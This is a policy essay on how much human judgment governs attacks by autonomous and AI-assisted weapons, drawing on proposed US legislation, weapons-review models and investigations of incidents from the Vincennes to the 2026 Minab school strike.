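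Ramos, the former Ranger platoon leader, writes that a child crouching by the road on a war-damaged street could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers have to work out which from the context. This supports leaving decisions to people on the spot. But the commander of an autonomous munition isn't on the street and made the decision up to ninety minutes earlier, so the argument from local knowledge is much stronger for a platoon leader with a rifle team than for a brigade commander whose munition has lost its link. People on the spot can also misjudge a situation, as Ramos did when he gave a mistaken order in 2009.

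Critics object that under this arrangement the quality of control depends on secret orders that commanders can change overnight. A legislator who supports the munition because an operator will confirm every target may never learn that a later order dropped that requirement. Governments have a good reason to keep the rules from the enemy, since tank crews who knew about the 250-meter margin would park beside the villages. But this doesn't justify hiding them from weapons reviewers, inspectors or legislators with security clearances.

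Being able to change orders can also improve control. McChrystal's directive protected Afghan civilians in ways that no reviewer of a bomb could have required in advance. The defenders have the better case on who should decide on a particular attack, but that doesn't mean the decision was good or that anyone made a considered decision.

### Writing the commander's judgment down in advance

Devitt proposes a way to keep human judgment in attacks that nobody can supervise. It is based on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide for themselves. In an advance control directive, a commander would record instructions and accepted limits for a weapon before it goes where people can't reach it or acts faster than they can follow. Devitt argues that such a weapon should have a directive if it is justified, but doesn't argue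 that any is justified.

The preparation matters as much as the document. A team that includes the commander, lawyers, engineers and operational experts would run the mission in simulation. They would slow down engagements that take milliseconds and speed up patrols that take weeks, so that people could think about each decision at a human pace. The commander would then sign a directive covering, among other things:

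- what the weapon can do and where it is vulnerable
- the terrain, weather and staffing that the plan assumes
- the missions and limits the commander authorizes
- the commander's goals and attitude to risk
- who is responsible for which functions
- what the weapon must record for later review

In the field, the weapon would compare what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive and act within the authorized limits. It would transmit its records when communications returned.

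The list of assumed conditions addresses the problem of the farming valley. If the directive stated the reviewers' condition about civilian vehicles in full, the commander would have to sign that it held for this attack, and couldn't rely on half-remembering it from a course.

Devitt acknowledges that advance care directives have shown some use, for instance with dementia patients, but that plenty of evidence shows they often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because conditions near the end of life change quickly and conversations can't cover every case. Devitt replies that a machine, unlike a patient, can't change its mind, and that commanders can confine it to a few functions they have planned for. This makes the machine more likely to follow orders but doesn't help the commander foresee more of what could happen.

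Suppose the brigade commander signs a directive for the jammed munition that authorizes strikes on tracked armored vehicles in open fields and excludes the villages. Forty minutes after launch, heavy rain floods a road, and an enemy armored carrier starts towing a trailer full of villagers to higher ground. The planning team had not foreseen this. The munition dives at the carrier because the target type, place and time all match the directive.

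A cautious commander might have added a default under which the munition attacks only if everything it detects fits a listed scenario. That would save the villagers if the software registered the trailer as something unusual. If it registered only a tracked vehicle in a field, the munition would still attack, because the scene would match a listed scenario. The default protects against surprises only when the sensors can detect that something is unusual. Devitt acknowledges that it can be very hard to know when a system is behaving in an untrustworthy way. In one of Devitt's examples, a sensor identifies an enemy truck with 95% confidence when the enemy has only put out cardboard cutouts of wheels.

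After this attack, the directive would still show investigators what the commander had considered, which default they had chosen and how long an unsupervised search they had accepted. It would be good evidence of the commander's judgment before launch, but it couldn't show that this judgment fitted what happened in the fortieth minute.

A commander who learns of a tank column at five and launches at seven also doesn't have time for days of simulation, so the brigade would probably rely on directives that specialists had prepared months earlier for general types of mission. A commander who signs such a directive without adapting it is in much the same position as one who copies yesterday's limits. Goose Green is also an awkward example for Devitt, because an advance control directive is itself a detailed plan, and the munition can't improvise when the plan fails.

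### Identifying who is responsible

The House bill has not become law. In the version that the Armed Services Committee reported on 15 June 2026, Section 1524 would give the Pentagon a year from enactment to revise Directive 3000.09 and related policies. The revisions would have to include procedures to identify the commanders or operators "responsible for authorizing, supervising, and terminating" a use of force that involves autonomous or AI-enabled systems. The committee added this requirement during its work on the bill. A subcommittee draft from May, part of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, called for accountability only in general terms.

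It would help if orders treated authorizing, supervising and terminating an attack as separate tasks. If the order names one officer as supervisor from launch until the time limit, the commander and the operator are less likely to each assume the other will make the last check on the villages. Planners would also have to decide whom to make responsible for ending an attack when jamming prevents anyone from doing so.

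But naming a supervisor doesn't show that the person had the information or time to do the job. The brigade could comply fully by naming one sergeant to supervise twelve munitions, even though the sergeant would be looking at other screens during three-quarters of the engagements.

Senate proposals go further in regulating how the weapons are used. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft would require the Pentagon to see that such systems are "designed and employed" so that commanders and operators can exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The word "employed" extends the standard from engineers to the people who write orders. Bill text from the U.S. Senate (2026) would also require the Secretary of Defense to ensure that personnel "consistently monitor" any deployed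 autonomous weapon that uses AI. If "consistently" means throughout the attack, the brigade couldn't lawfully leave its munition searching after the link fails. The Pentagon would probably argue that the brigade only has to monitor the munition when it can.

### What the Autonomous Warfare Command would decide

A new headquarters may soon write much of the guidance on how American forces use autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A planning team is to bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star officer, and the command is to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. Each service will also set up a component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker,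 2026).

The approved mission of the Autonomous Warfare Command is mostly about supply. The planners describe it as working with industry to build and sustain affordable uncrewed weapons quickly, adapt them and win "the cost exchange" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The published description gives the command no role in rules of engagement, levels of supervision or the approval of attacks. Unless that changes, the combatant commanders who run operations in each region would presumably keep making those decisions.

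The planners want the new command to have "service-like authorities". The closest precedent is US Special Operations Command, whose commander has a legal duty to develop doctrine and tactics for special operations. With similar powers, the new command could write the manuals and courses that teach units what reviewers assumed. A new combatant command needs legislation, but the planners wrote in their memo of 30 November that if Congress doesn't act, the Secretary can delegate the authorities already available.

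The House bill would require an existing body, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, to write doctrine on the use of autonomous systems within 180 days of enactment. The doctrine would have to cover tactics and compliance with legal and safety requirements. Regular reports to Congress would have to show how quickly lessons from operations lead to changes in doctrine, training and software, but not whether the changed doctrine still fits the conditions under which officials approved each weapon.

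## Attaching conditions and expiry dates to a review

If a brigade can lose track of what the reviewers assumed, one remedy is to change the review. Officials could demand stronger proof that a weapon works, treat their approval as one of many controls over the weapon's life, restrict the approval to stated conditions, or have it expire. They would learn more about the weapon from any of these changes, but it is less clear that they would learn more about what a person decides in an attack.

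### Trusting the test instead of the operator

Deveraux (2026) calls the use of lethal autonomous weapons a gap in Pentagon policy and makes certification one pillar of a framework for filling it. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, goes further, arguing that meaningful human control is illusory and that governments should insist on "meaningful human certification" instead. To certify a weapon, its makers and the military would have to prove in rigorous tests that it performs better than people would in similar circumstances.

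The argument starts from how people perform under pressure. On 14 April 1994, US F-15 pilots patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two American Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. The pilots had about as much direct control over their weapons as anyone can have. One crew member on a radar plane had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but another, who was talking to the fighters, never heard about it. One government investigation counted 130 human errors behind the accident.

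Even an attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and react, and a pilot releasing a weapon must also fly the aircraft and watch for enemy missiles. Some weapons send back pictures until impact, giving the operator a last chance to redirect them. Cummings doubts this helps much, because people in a hurry tend to overlook relevant information.

Cummings thinks the most meaningful control comes before an attack, when people decide which targets to attack and under what conditions. Certification would require a senior decision-maker to certify that a target is legitimate and engineers to show that the weapon can identify and hit such a target more reliably than a person. The Tomahawk cruise missile already meets the reliability standard for fixed, well-mapped targets. It can hit a building from more than 1,000 miles away with an accuracy of meters, and it has no pilot to get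 tired or be shot down.

This case is strong for a target like a bridge, because analysts can study the bridge for weeks and someone watching the last five seconds of video will rarely know anything they missed. Cummings accepts that the case is weaker for weapons that must recognize moving targets. In 2019, image-recognition software could fail on a school bus lying on its side, and engineers did not know how to test for such errors in advance. The software has improved a great deal since then, but Wood and Hamilton wrote in September 2026 that small changes in training can still shift a model's behavior in ways that are hard to trace.

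A weapon that makes fewer mistakes than people in one place may also make more in another. Suppose drone pilots wrongly attack 2% of civilian vehicles of every kind. The loitering munition wrongly attacked 1% in trials, so it would outperform the pilots there and receive its certificate. But if half the traffic in the farming valley were tractors, the munition would be expected to wrongly attack 40 civilian vehicles, compared with 8 for the pilots. A commander who relied on the certificate in the valley would choose the wrong weapon, even though the certificate was accurate.

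Cummings mostly compares people with machines, but a person can also supervise a munition. An operator who can only call off a strike can't directly cause a wrong one, though they might cancel a correct one. Even a tired operator who caught a fifth of the mistakes would spare 8 of those 40 vehicles. Supervision requires staff and a working radio link, and it might tempt a commander to accept riskier attacks. But if a munition takes ten seconds to reach its target, an operator can still be useful despite a half-second delay.

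Another of Cummings's examples shows why people still have to exercise judgment in each attack, however well a weapon performs in tests. In May 1999, the US Air Force bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with a satellite-guided bomb, killing three journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The intended target was a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the officials who checked the target missed the error.

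The failure in Belgrade was in certifying the target, which somebody has to do again for every attack. Cummings's proposal therefore keeps the human decision but moves it to before launch. When a munition searches a valley, nobody certifies a particular target. The commander approves a class of targets within an area, and nobody can tell from the engineers' certificate whether the commander considered who else was in it.

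### Many controls over a weapon's life

The Australian government spreads control over more stages. In March 2019 it gave the Geneva talks a paper on its "system of control". Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019) quotes Australia's description of a system that "incrementally builds upon itself" through design, development, training and use. Devitt's summary of the Australian approach has five stages. *Bridging the Legal Gap Between Principles and Standards in Military AI* (Sanders, 2024) lists nine, starting with the government's strategic priorities. An evaluation after each action feeds lessons back to the other stages.

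Sanders, a former Australian Army legal officer, uses the example of a rifle to show that humans control a weapon in more ways than by pulling the trigger. A government decides to buy the rifle, testers confirm that it performs as expected, and lawyers check that this performance meets legal standards. The soldier learns how to use it and what its limits are, and orders restrict when the soldier may fire.

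The same reasoning suggests that a person does not necessarily have to control an autonomous weapon at the moment it strikes. Sanders writes that a weapon with the right design and limits could lawfully kill without human intervention after the decision to deploy it. One such limit might block strikes when nobody can adequately weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage.

In *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)*, Cottier presents a November 2022 draft resolution from a committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly. The draft calls for human control at every stage of a weapon's life. Whoever activates the weapon must understand how it will work in the given circumstances and what risks it poses to civilians there. The draft is less firm about control after activation, which "may be thought necessary" because people may need to intervene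 to make up for shortcomings in the weapon's development or in the decision to activate it. The committee did not suggest that a good design could make up for a commander who knew nothing about the area.

Whether many partial controls add up to control in one attack depends on how they relate to each other. Some are backups. Suppose four separate checks could each catch a faulty sensor, and each misses the fault a fifth of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all four miss it is

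0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or 0.16%

This is the best argument for the life-cycle view, but it is weaker in practice because testers, lawyers and senior officials often rely on the same trials. If those trials included no tractors, all three groups can miss the same problem.

Other controls each provide something different that the person needs, so adding more requirements makes complete success less likely. Suppose each of the six things a person needs to judge an attack, such as current information about civilians and a way to stop the weapon, is in place in 90% of attacks, independently of the others. All six are then in place in

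0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53, or 53% of attacks

A fifth check of the sensor does nothing to improve that figure if what the commander lacks is a report on the villages.

Sanders identifies other weaknesses. The system largely describes what modern militaries already do, so adopting it takes little effort, but militaries could also easily adopt it in name only. It still needs a legal standard for each stage and a way to enforce earlier limits at later stages. Responsibility can also become so diffuse that everyone treats legal compliance as "someone else's problem", and each group might rely on a safeguard that the other has given up. For example, reviewers might accept the munition's weak sensor because an operator will be watching, while the brigade accepts a poor radio link because the reviewers approved the sensor.

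Australia reviews new weapons to ensure that forces operate them "within acceptable systems of control", according to *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* (Devitt and Copeland, 2021). Australia is probably right that human control comes from such systems, and its approach gives reviewers a good reason to consider later stages. But reviewers can examine only the plans for those stages. If the brigade skips its last check on the villages, the plan for that check doesn't give anyone control over the attack.

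### Approval for stated conditions

Reviewers could also approve a weapon only for the uses they have good evidence about. For the munition, they might specify tracked vehicles, open ground with fewer civilian vehicles than tanks, one operator per munition and a particular version of the software. Lawyers can already do something like this. According to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), American legal reviewers consider whether the law restricts a weapon's use and whether the weapon needs its own training or rules of engagement.

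Such conditions make an approval more informative, because tests can support a claim about open ground much better than a claim about every battlefield. But some conditions are harder to enforce than others.

| Condition | What could hold a unit to it | What reviewers still can't know |
|---|---|---|
| One version of the software | A lock that stops the munition from arming with any other version | How that version will behave in unfamiliar terrain |
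| Tracked vehicles only | Removing every other target profile | Whether tracked ambulances are working in the area |
| One operator per munition | A control station that accepts only one munition | Whether the operator is watching |
| Fewer civilian vehicles than tanks | A count before each launch | Whether anyone made the count |

Engineers can build the first three conditions into the equipment. The last one matters most in the farming valley, and it depends entirely on what people do before each launch.

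Limits on a weapon's mode of operation need the same care. Just Security notes that only doctrine and policy keep some weapons semi-autonomous. The maker of the Kargu-2, a Turkish strike drone, says that a human operator carries out its precision strikes. A 2021 United Nations report described the drone's possible use in Libya, where it may have attacked convoys and retreating fighters without a data link. Some analysts concluded that it had operated fully autonomously, which the manufacturer disputes. If a weapon can operate in a forbidden mode, reviewers have to trust every unit that receives it to leave that mode off.

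Elizabeth Minor argued in Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), a discussion paper for the Geneva talks, that reviewers have no specific legal basis for asking about human control unless a law requires such control. A review checks a weapon against existing legal obligations and doesn't create new ones. Minor therefore wanted an international treaty to require meaningful human control, with national reviews as one way of implementing it.

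This argument is strongest if, as some lawyers think, existing law regulates only a weapon's effects. If the ICRC is right that people must make the legal judgments, reviewers already have a basis for asking about human control. American officials also consider human judgment in their policy review, though no treaty requires it. But a government can waive or rewrite its own policy, so Minor is right that a treaty would give reviewers a firmer basis for asking.

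Minor's suggested questions are more useful than simply requiring "appropriate" judgment. Reviewers would ask what besides military objects might match the munition's target profile. They would also ask whether a commander can limit the area and time enough to assess the strikes that might follow, and whether the munition sends back enough information for the commander to decide if it should continue. The answers affect each other, so a munition with a broad target profile might need a smaller area and a shorter running time. Minor does not say exactly where control becomes insufficient. Most of the questions concern what a commander *can* know or do, which is about as much as reviewers can establish before an attack.

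Minor also argues that changes to an approved weapon should lead to a new review. If the military takes an armed drone that people fly directly and connects it to a separate computer that chooses its targets, reviewers should examine the whole arrangement again, even if the aircraft is the same. A software update can change human control just as much.

Frequent software updates make this rule hard to apply. According to Wood and Hamilton, models benefit from retraining on new data from the war zone, but testing a version can take longer than producing the next one. Suppose engineers retrain a munition's model every two weeks, and testing and review take ten weeks. By the time officials approve one version, engineers will have produced five more. If every update needs a new review, soldiers will always be using old software against an enemy that may have changed its camouflage.

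Limiting new reviews to substantial changes would save time, but someone would have to decide which updates are substantial before anyone has tested them. Adding a few hundred pictures of snow-covered tanks to the training data may look minor but still change how the munition classifies tractors.

Wood and Hamilton propose putting legal and operational advisers inside defense companies, which could help. An adviser who sees each version as engineers build it might know which tests it needs, and reviewers would have less to learn when that version reached them. But Wood and Hamilton accept that these models would still be hard to test quickly with less bureaucracy. The adviser also wouldn't know that a brigade had started using the munition in farmland unless someone there reported it.

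Officials could make the conditions even narrower. An approval for steppe in summer is better evidence about a summer attack on steppe than an approval for open ground in general. At the extreme, officials could approve one munition for one area of six kilometers by four, from 7:00 to 8:30 on a particular morning. They would then be approving a specific attack, and would need the commander's information to do it well.

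### The Coons-Reed bill

When a weapon's approval expires, officials have to review the weapon again, even if nobody has noticed a change. Over two years, traffic in an area may grow, the enemy may build better decoys, and units may go from one munition per operator to twelve. Each of these changes may happen in steps that seem too small to report.

The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced in the U.S. Senate on 8 June 2026, would make approvals of autonomous weapons valid for three years. Weapons already approved or exempted under Directive 3000.09 would need a new approval unless they belonged to one of the bill's own exempt categories. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering would verify that weapons met the criteria, consulting the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding. The bill gives no formal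 vote to the Pentagon's policy chief, who has one under the directive.

By 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee had put much of the bill into its draft of the annual defense bill, with its Republican majority's agreement. The Arms Control Association reported that the draft would write the existing review process into law. The association did not mention the three-year limit, which may have been dropped.

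Three years is a long approval period for this kind of software. Engineers who retrained the munition every two weeks would produce 78 versions before the approval expired. If a brigade changed how it used the munition at a random point in the three years, the next scheduled review would be eighteen months away on average.

The rule on variants could make the gap longer. Under the bill, a "substantially similar variant" of an approved weapon also counts as approved. That is sensible if the only change is a longer-lasting battery, but the bill does not define similarity, and two munitions with identical parts can behave differently if engineers trained them on different data. On a strict reading, a variant must resemble a weapon that officials have verified, so the Army could not move far from the original through many small changes. The senators could have stated that limit explicitly in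 the bill.

Under other provisions, the Pentagon's testing director would have to ensure that changes made to a weapon between reviews undergo appropriate tests, so that they don't weaken critical safety features. If an update added a new operating state, such as a search mode for use without a radio link, the director could order separate tests of it. This would catch some problems long before the three years were up. But the director's office may struggle to do this work. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

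The bill also seems to define the levels of human judgment, as critics of the word "appropriate" have wanted. Its two levels depend on the risk a weapon poses if it fails to act as designed. A Level 1 weapon poses "little to no risk to human life or safety", and a Level 2 weapon poses a moderate to high risk.

These levels grade the harm a failure could do, not what a person must know, consider or decide. The loitering munition would be at Level 2 whether an operator watched it for the whole ninety minutes or launched it with no radio link, although the operator's decisions would be very different. The bill doesn't attach different duties to the two levels of weapon either. The grading also covers only failures, so it leaves out unsupervised strikes on the right target.

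A scale of human judgment would have to describe what the person does at each level. At one level, for example, someone might confirm each target. At another, someone might watch the attack and be able to stop it. At a third, a commander might assess the area and set limits in advance but be unable to intervene. Officials could then say which level they had assumed when they approved the weapon, and a commander could tell whether the brigade's orders matched it.

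One exception in the bill is close to Cummings's position. The bill generally requires monitoring of autonomous weapons that use AI, but the Secretary of Defense could exempt a weapon that nobody continuously monitors after finding it safer and more reliable, for its intended use, than approved alternatives under continuous human supervision. The Secretary would have to notify the congressional defense committees, and any of them could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days.

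Congress would at least know about the intended use in advance. But the bill's main requirements, including the three-year limit and monitoring, would no longer apply to an exempt weapon. Nor would the testing rules for later changes, which cover only weapons under the bill's general policy. The Secretary's finding that the munition was safer than supervised weapons might be sound for open ground in the year it was made, but the bill would not require anyone to repeat the comparison if brigades later used the munition in farmland. A separate ban on using lethal autonomous weapons without "appropriate levels of human judgment" would still apply, but it doesn't specify what people must do.

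The bill would also let the Under Secretary temporarily waive the updated legal review "for longer than one year" in response to a real conflict or a compelling national interest. The senators may have meant "no longer than one year". On either reading, officials could postpone the review during a war, when the enemy, the terrain and the software are all likely to be changing fastest.

### What repeated reviews would still miss

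When the approval for a weapon already in service expires, the bill would have officials review the weapon "as if it had not been deployed". This probably just means that a weapon gets no special credit for already being in use. But by then the weapon might have been used in combat for three years, and officials would apply criteria meant for one that had never been used. They could ask for evidence from its attacks, though the criteria don't require them to.

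The best route for such evidence is the regime for monitoring changes in environment, data and use, which the bill takes almost unchanged from the directive. The monitors need to know where units launched their munitions, so they can notice when brigades have moved from steppe to farmland, and how many munitions each operator was watching, so they can notice when supervision has declined.

Even if officials repeated their review every month, they would still be assessing a type of munition in a kind of place. They could learn that brigades now often use the munition near villages, and tighten the conditions on its use. But they would not learn from this whether the commander of a particular attack knew that people had returned to a nearby village.

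Totals from many attacks can also be ambiguous. Suppose the monitors find that operators called off no munitions in the last 200 attacks. Perhaps every target was a tank in an empty field, or perhaps the operators had stopped checking the targets. The committee's draft would require records of target selection and a repository of incidents. These might help, but an unsupervised strike on a real tank would probably not count as an incident. To find out why nobody intervened, someone would have to examine individual attacks, including those that seemed to go well.

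## What investigations of past attacks have established

Militaries already investigate some individual attacks, almost always because something went visibly wrong. These investigations are a good test of the fourth premise, that only an examination afterwards can show whether people exercised judgment. Two of the best-documented cases involve Cold War air defenses, the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot batteries in the 2003 Iraq war. Neither system used machine learning, so the cases don't indicate how often a current weapon will fail, but they do show what investigators can learn about the people involved.

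### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with Iranian military aircraft. About seven minutes later, the cruiser shot down the Airbus with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard.

The Navy had built and tested Aegis, which links a ship's radar, computers and missiles, mainly to defend a fleet in the open ocean against a massed Soviet attack. It tracked aircraft accurately but couldn't distinguish an Airbus from an F-14 fighter, so the crew had to identify aircraft themselves. The rules of engagement stressed that captains didn't have to wait for an enemy to fire first, because an Iraqi jet had killed 37 sailors on the frigate Stark a year earlier. The crew also knew that Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas.

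Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official investigation, could compare the crew's statements with data that the ship's computers had recorded.

| | What crew members reported | What the ship recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Height shortly before launch | About 7,800 feet and descending | About 12,000 feet and climbing |
| Speed | About 450 knots | About 380 knots |
| Transponder signal | A military code linked to F-14s | A civilian code |

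In its first public account, the Pentagon also said that the aircraft was descending and outside the commercial air route. Fogarty found that it had climbed steadily inside the route from takeoff until the missiles hit. The military code probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because an operator had left the equipment that reads these signals pointed there while the Airbus flew on.

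Captain Will Rogers exercised judgment. He had the crew send radio warnings, held his fire as the aircraft came closer, and then decided to shoot, all within about three minutes and forty seconds of learning of the possible threat. But his information was wrong, and Fogarty attributed the errors to stress and to unconscious distortion of the data by people who expected an attack. Neither a log of only the captain's order nor the crew's honest recollections would have revealed these errors.

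The case therefore supports the fourth premise, with a qualification. Participants in an attack can say afterwards what they did, which is some evidence even without an inquiry. But on the Vincennes, several participants were sincerely mistaken about what their screens had displayed.

The inquiry also found that the large displays in the ship's command center did not show an aircraft's altitude, a problem reviewers could have caught years earlier. Officers had to read changing numbers on a small screen or rely on what someone called out. Admiral William Crowe, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, recommended changing the displays when he endorsed the report.

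Nobody has fully explained why crew members reported a descent. Some later analysts think the computers had reassigned the Airbus's original track number to a distant Navy plane that was descending, and that someone looked up the old number. The public version of Fogarty's report did not disclose that the Vincennes was in Iranian waters when it fired, a fact Crowe acknowledged in 1992.

### Patriot batteries in the 2003 Iraq war

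On 23 March 2003, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The pilot of an American F-16 then received a warning that a radar had locked on, fired at it, and hit a Patriot radar, but nobody was hurt. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq.

The British board of inquiry into the Tornado found failures in the equipment and the orders. The battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because its criteria for such missiles were too broad for the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, wasn't working. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had limited information about the surrounding airspace. The rules of engagement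 let them fire in self-defense, and they had about a minute to decide.

These soldiers had completed their training, but the board found that it had concentrated on recognizing generic threats and had not taught them enough about spotting false alarms. A reviewer who checked only whether the crew was trained would have missed this problem.

In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes that the battery in the F/A-18 case had its launchers on standby when a false track of a ballistic missile appeared. A superior officer ordered the launchers brought to "ready" to prepare for a possible launch. Because the battery was in automatic mode, it fired once the launchers were ready. The soldiers had followed the order to ready the launchers, but nobody had decided to shoot at that moment.

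In a January 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, described the system's operating procedure as largely automatic and said crews were trained to trust the software. The board found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed badly, as it had in many earlier training exercises. The military therefore had evidence of this weakness before the war but still sent the batteries into crowded airspace.

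The board's figures also give a real example of the problem that the farming valley illustrated. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. Shooting down two friendly aircraft works out at one for every 20,500 sorties, a rate that sounds excellent. Yet of the eleven targets in those engagements, two were friendly:

2 / (9 + 2) ≈ 18%

Testers would have struggled to detect such a rare error. To show with 95% confidence that it occurred at most once in 20,500 engagements, they would have needed about 61,000 independent trials without a failure. Investigators had an easier task because they knew which two engagements to examine.

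The British board could not establish for certain why the Tornado's transponder failed, but it thought a loss of power was the most likely cause.

### The hospital in Kunduz

People can make similar mistakes when they aim every shot themselves. In the early hours of 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship, a plane whose crew fires cannons at ground targets, attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) ran the hospital and had given the military its coordinates.

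US Central Command (CENTCOM), which then ran American operations in Afghanistan, published a redacted investigation in April 2016. The hospital was on the military's no-strike list, and checking that list should have protected it. But the crew had taken off early to help troops who seemed to be in danger, without a full briefing and without loading the list. Equipment on the plane then failed, so headquarters could not send the list during the flight.

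Afghan forces had asked for a strike on a building several hundred meters from the hospital. The gunship's crew believed someone had fired a missile at the plane and moved to a wider orbit, where the coordinates pointed to an open field. The crew looked for a building that matched the verbal description and settled on the hospital. When the plane returned to its original orbit, its targeting system pointed to the correct building, but the crew trusted the description and kept aiming at the hospital.

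People in at least two places could have stopped the gunship's attack on the hospital. About a minute before the gunship opened fire, its crew sent the hospital's coordinates to headquarters. Staff there had the list of protected sites and could have checked the coordinates against it, but they did not realize in time what the coordinates meant. Investigators also found that the American commander on the ground lacked the authority to order the attack.

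CENTCOM concluded that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but that they had committed no war crime because they did not know they were hitting a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative punishments. MSF disputed the official account, including its finding that the attack lasted about half an hour. MSF staff said it lasted an hour or more. MSF asked for an independent international inquiry, which never took place.

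In this case, the crew fixed on a first impression and people at headquarters missed information they already had. None of this depended on autonomy. An autonomous munition given the right coordinates could have avoided the crew's error, but a commander who sent it to the wrong building would have repeated the error at headquarters.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, at least one American Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), the local prosecutor's final count was 156 dead, 120 of them pupils. Iranian state media had reported higher totals.

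A Tomahawk flies to a target that people have chosen, so this was not an attack by an autonomous weapon system. The attack is relevant to human judgment because American forces were using AI to help choose targets, and officials have given conflicting accounts of whether that contributed.

The US government has made very little public. It opened a formal investigation in March after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault, an unnamed official told NPR (WYSU, 2026). On 19 May, CENTCOM commander Admiral Brad Cooper told Congress that the case was complex because the school was on an active Iranian Revolutionary Guard cruise missile base (Al-Monitor, 2026). He also said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In mid-October, Bloomberg reported that the findings would not be published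 until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

In September 2026 a United Nations fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Its experts concluded that the missile was aimed at the school building and had not strayed from the military compound nearby. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, the report is not legally binding, and the US government rejects it. If the experts are right about the aim point, the missile worked as its testers said it would, and the failure was in choosing the target, as in the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

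Much of the rest comes from unnamed officials speaking to journalists, and remains allegation until the Pentagon publishes its evidence. According to these officials, as reported by Crust News, CENTCOM took its coordinates from an outdated entry in a Defense Intelligence Agency database that treated the school as part of the Guard compound. Just Security describes the reported error as outdated target coding. The physical change was visible in satellite images, which show that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017, according to Washington Post reporting in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

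An analyst may have noticed changes at the site in 2019. The Decoder, relaying the Los Angeles Times, writes that the analyst flagged them in a note that never reached the people choosing targets because the systems holding the information weren't connected. The software for developing targets also contained alerts to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, which cites CNN. CNN's sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

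If that is true, commanders could have used the alerts to catch the mistake but chose not to. A review of the software beforehand could have confirmed that the alerts worked. Only records from that week could show which officers saw the alert for this site, what it showed about the age of the data, and whether they considered it or dismissed it along with hundreds of others. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The argument is strong on the reported facts, but Human Rights Watch made it in March, based on a preliminary finding.

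### Whether an automated tool contributed to the Minab strike

Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, a program that combines intelligence from many sources, to identify priority targets in Iran and help choose the weapons. Anthropic's Claude model worked inside Maven, and earlier press reports relayed by The Decoder credited it with suggesting about 1,000 targets on the first day. These reports do not establish that Maven or Claude suggested the school as a target.

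In a preliminary inquiry into the strike on a school in Iran, investigators considered whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame, but officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause, according to a New York Times article in Oman Observer, *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that the compound had probably been on a list that people had compiled over decades. Reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the last day or two before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they could have asked for a software comparison of old and new images, but it was unclear whether anyone did.

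By September, the reported findings had changed. Officials involved in the unreleased review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated images, staffing cuts and an overreliance on AI had all contributed to the strike, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). The headline overstates this, since the Pentagon has not publicly blamed AI or any other cause.

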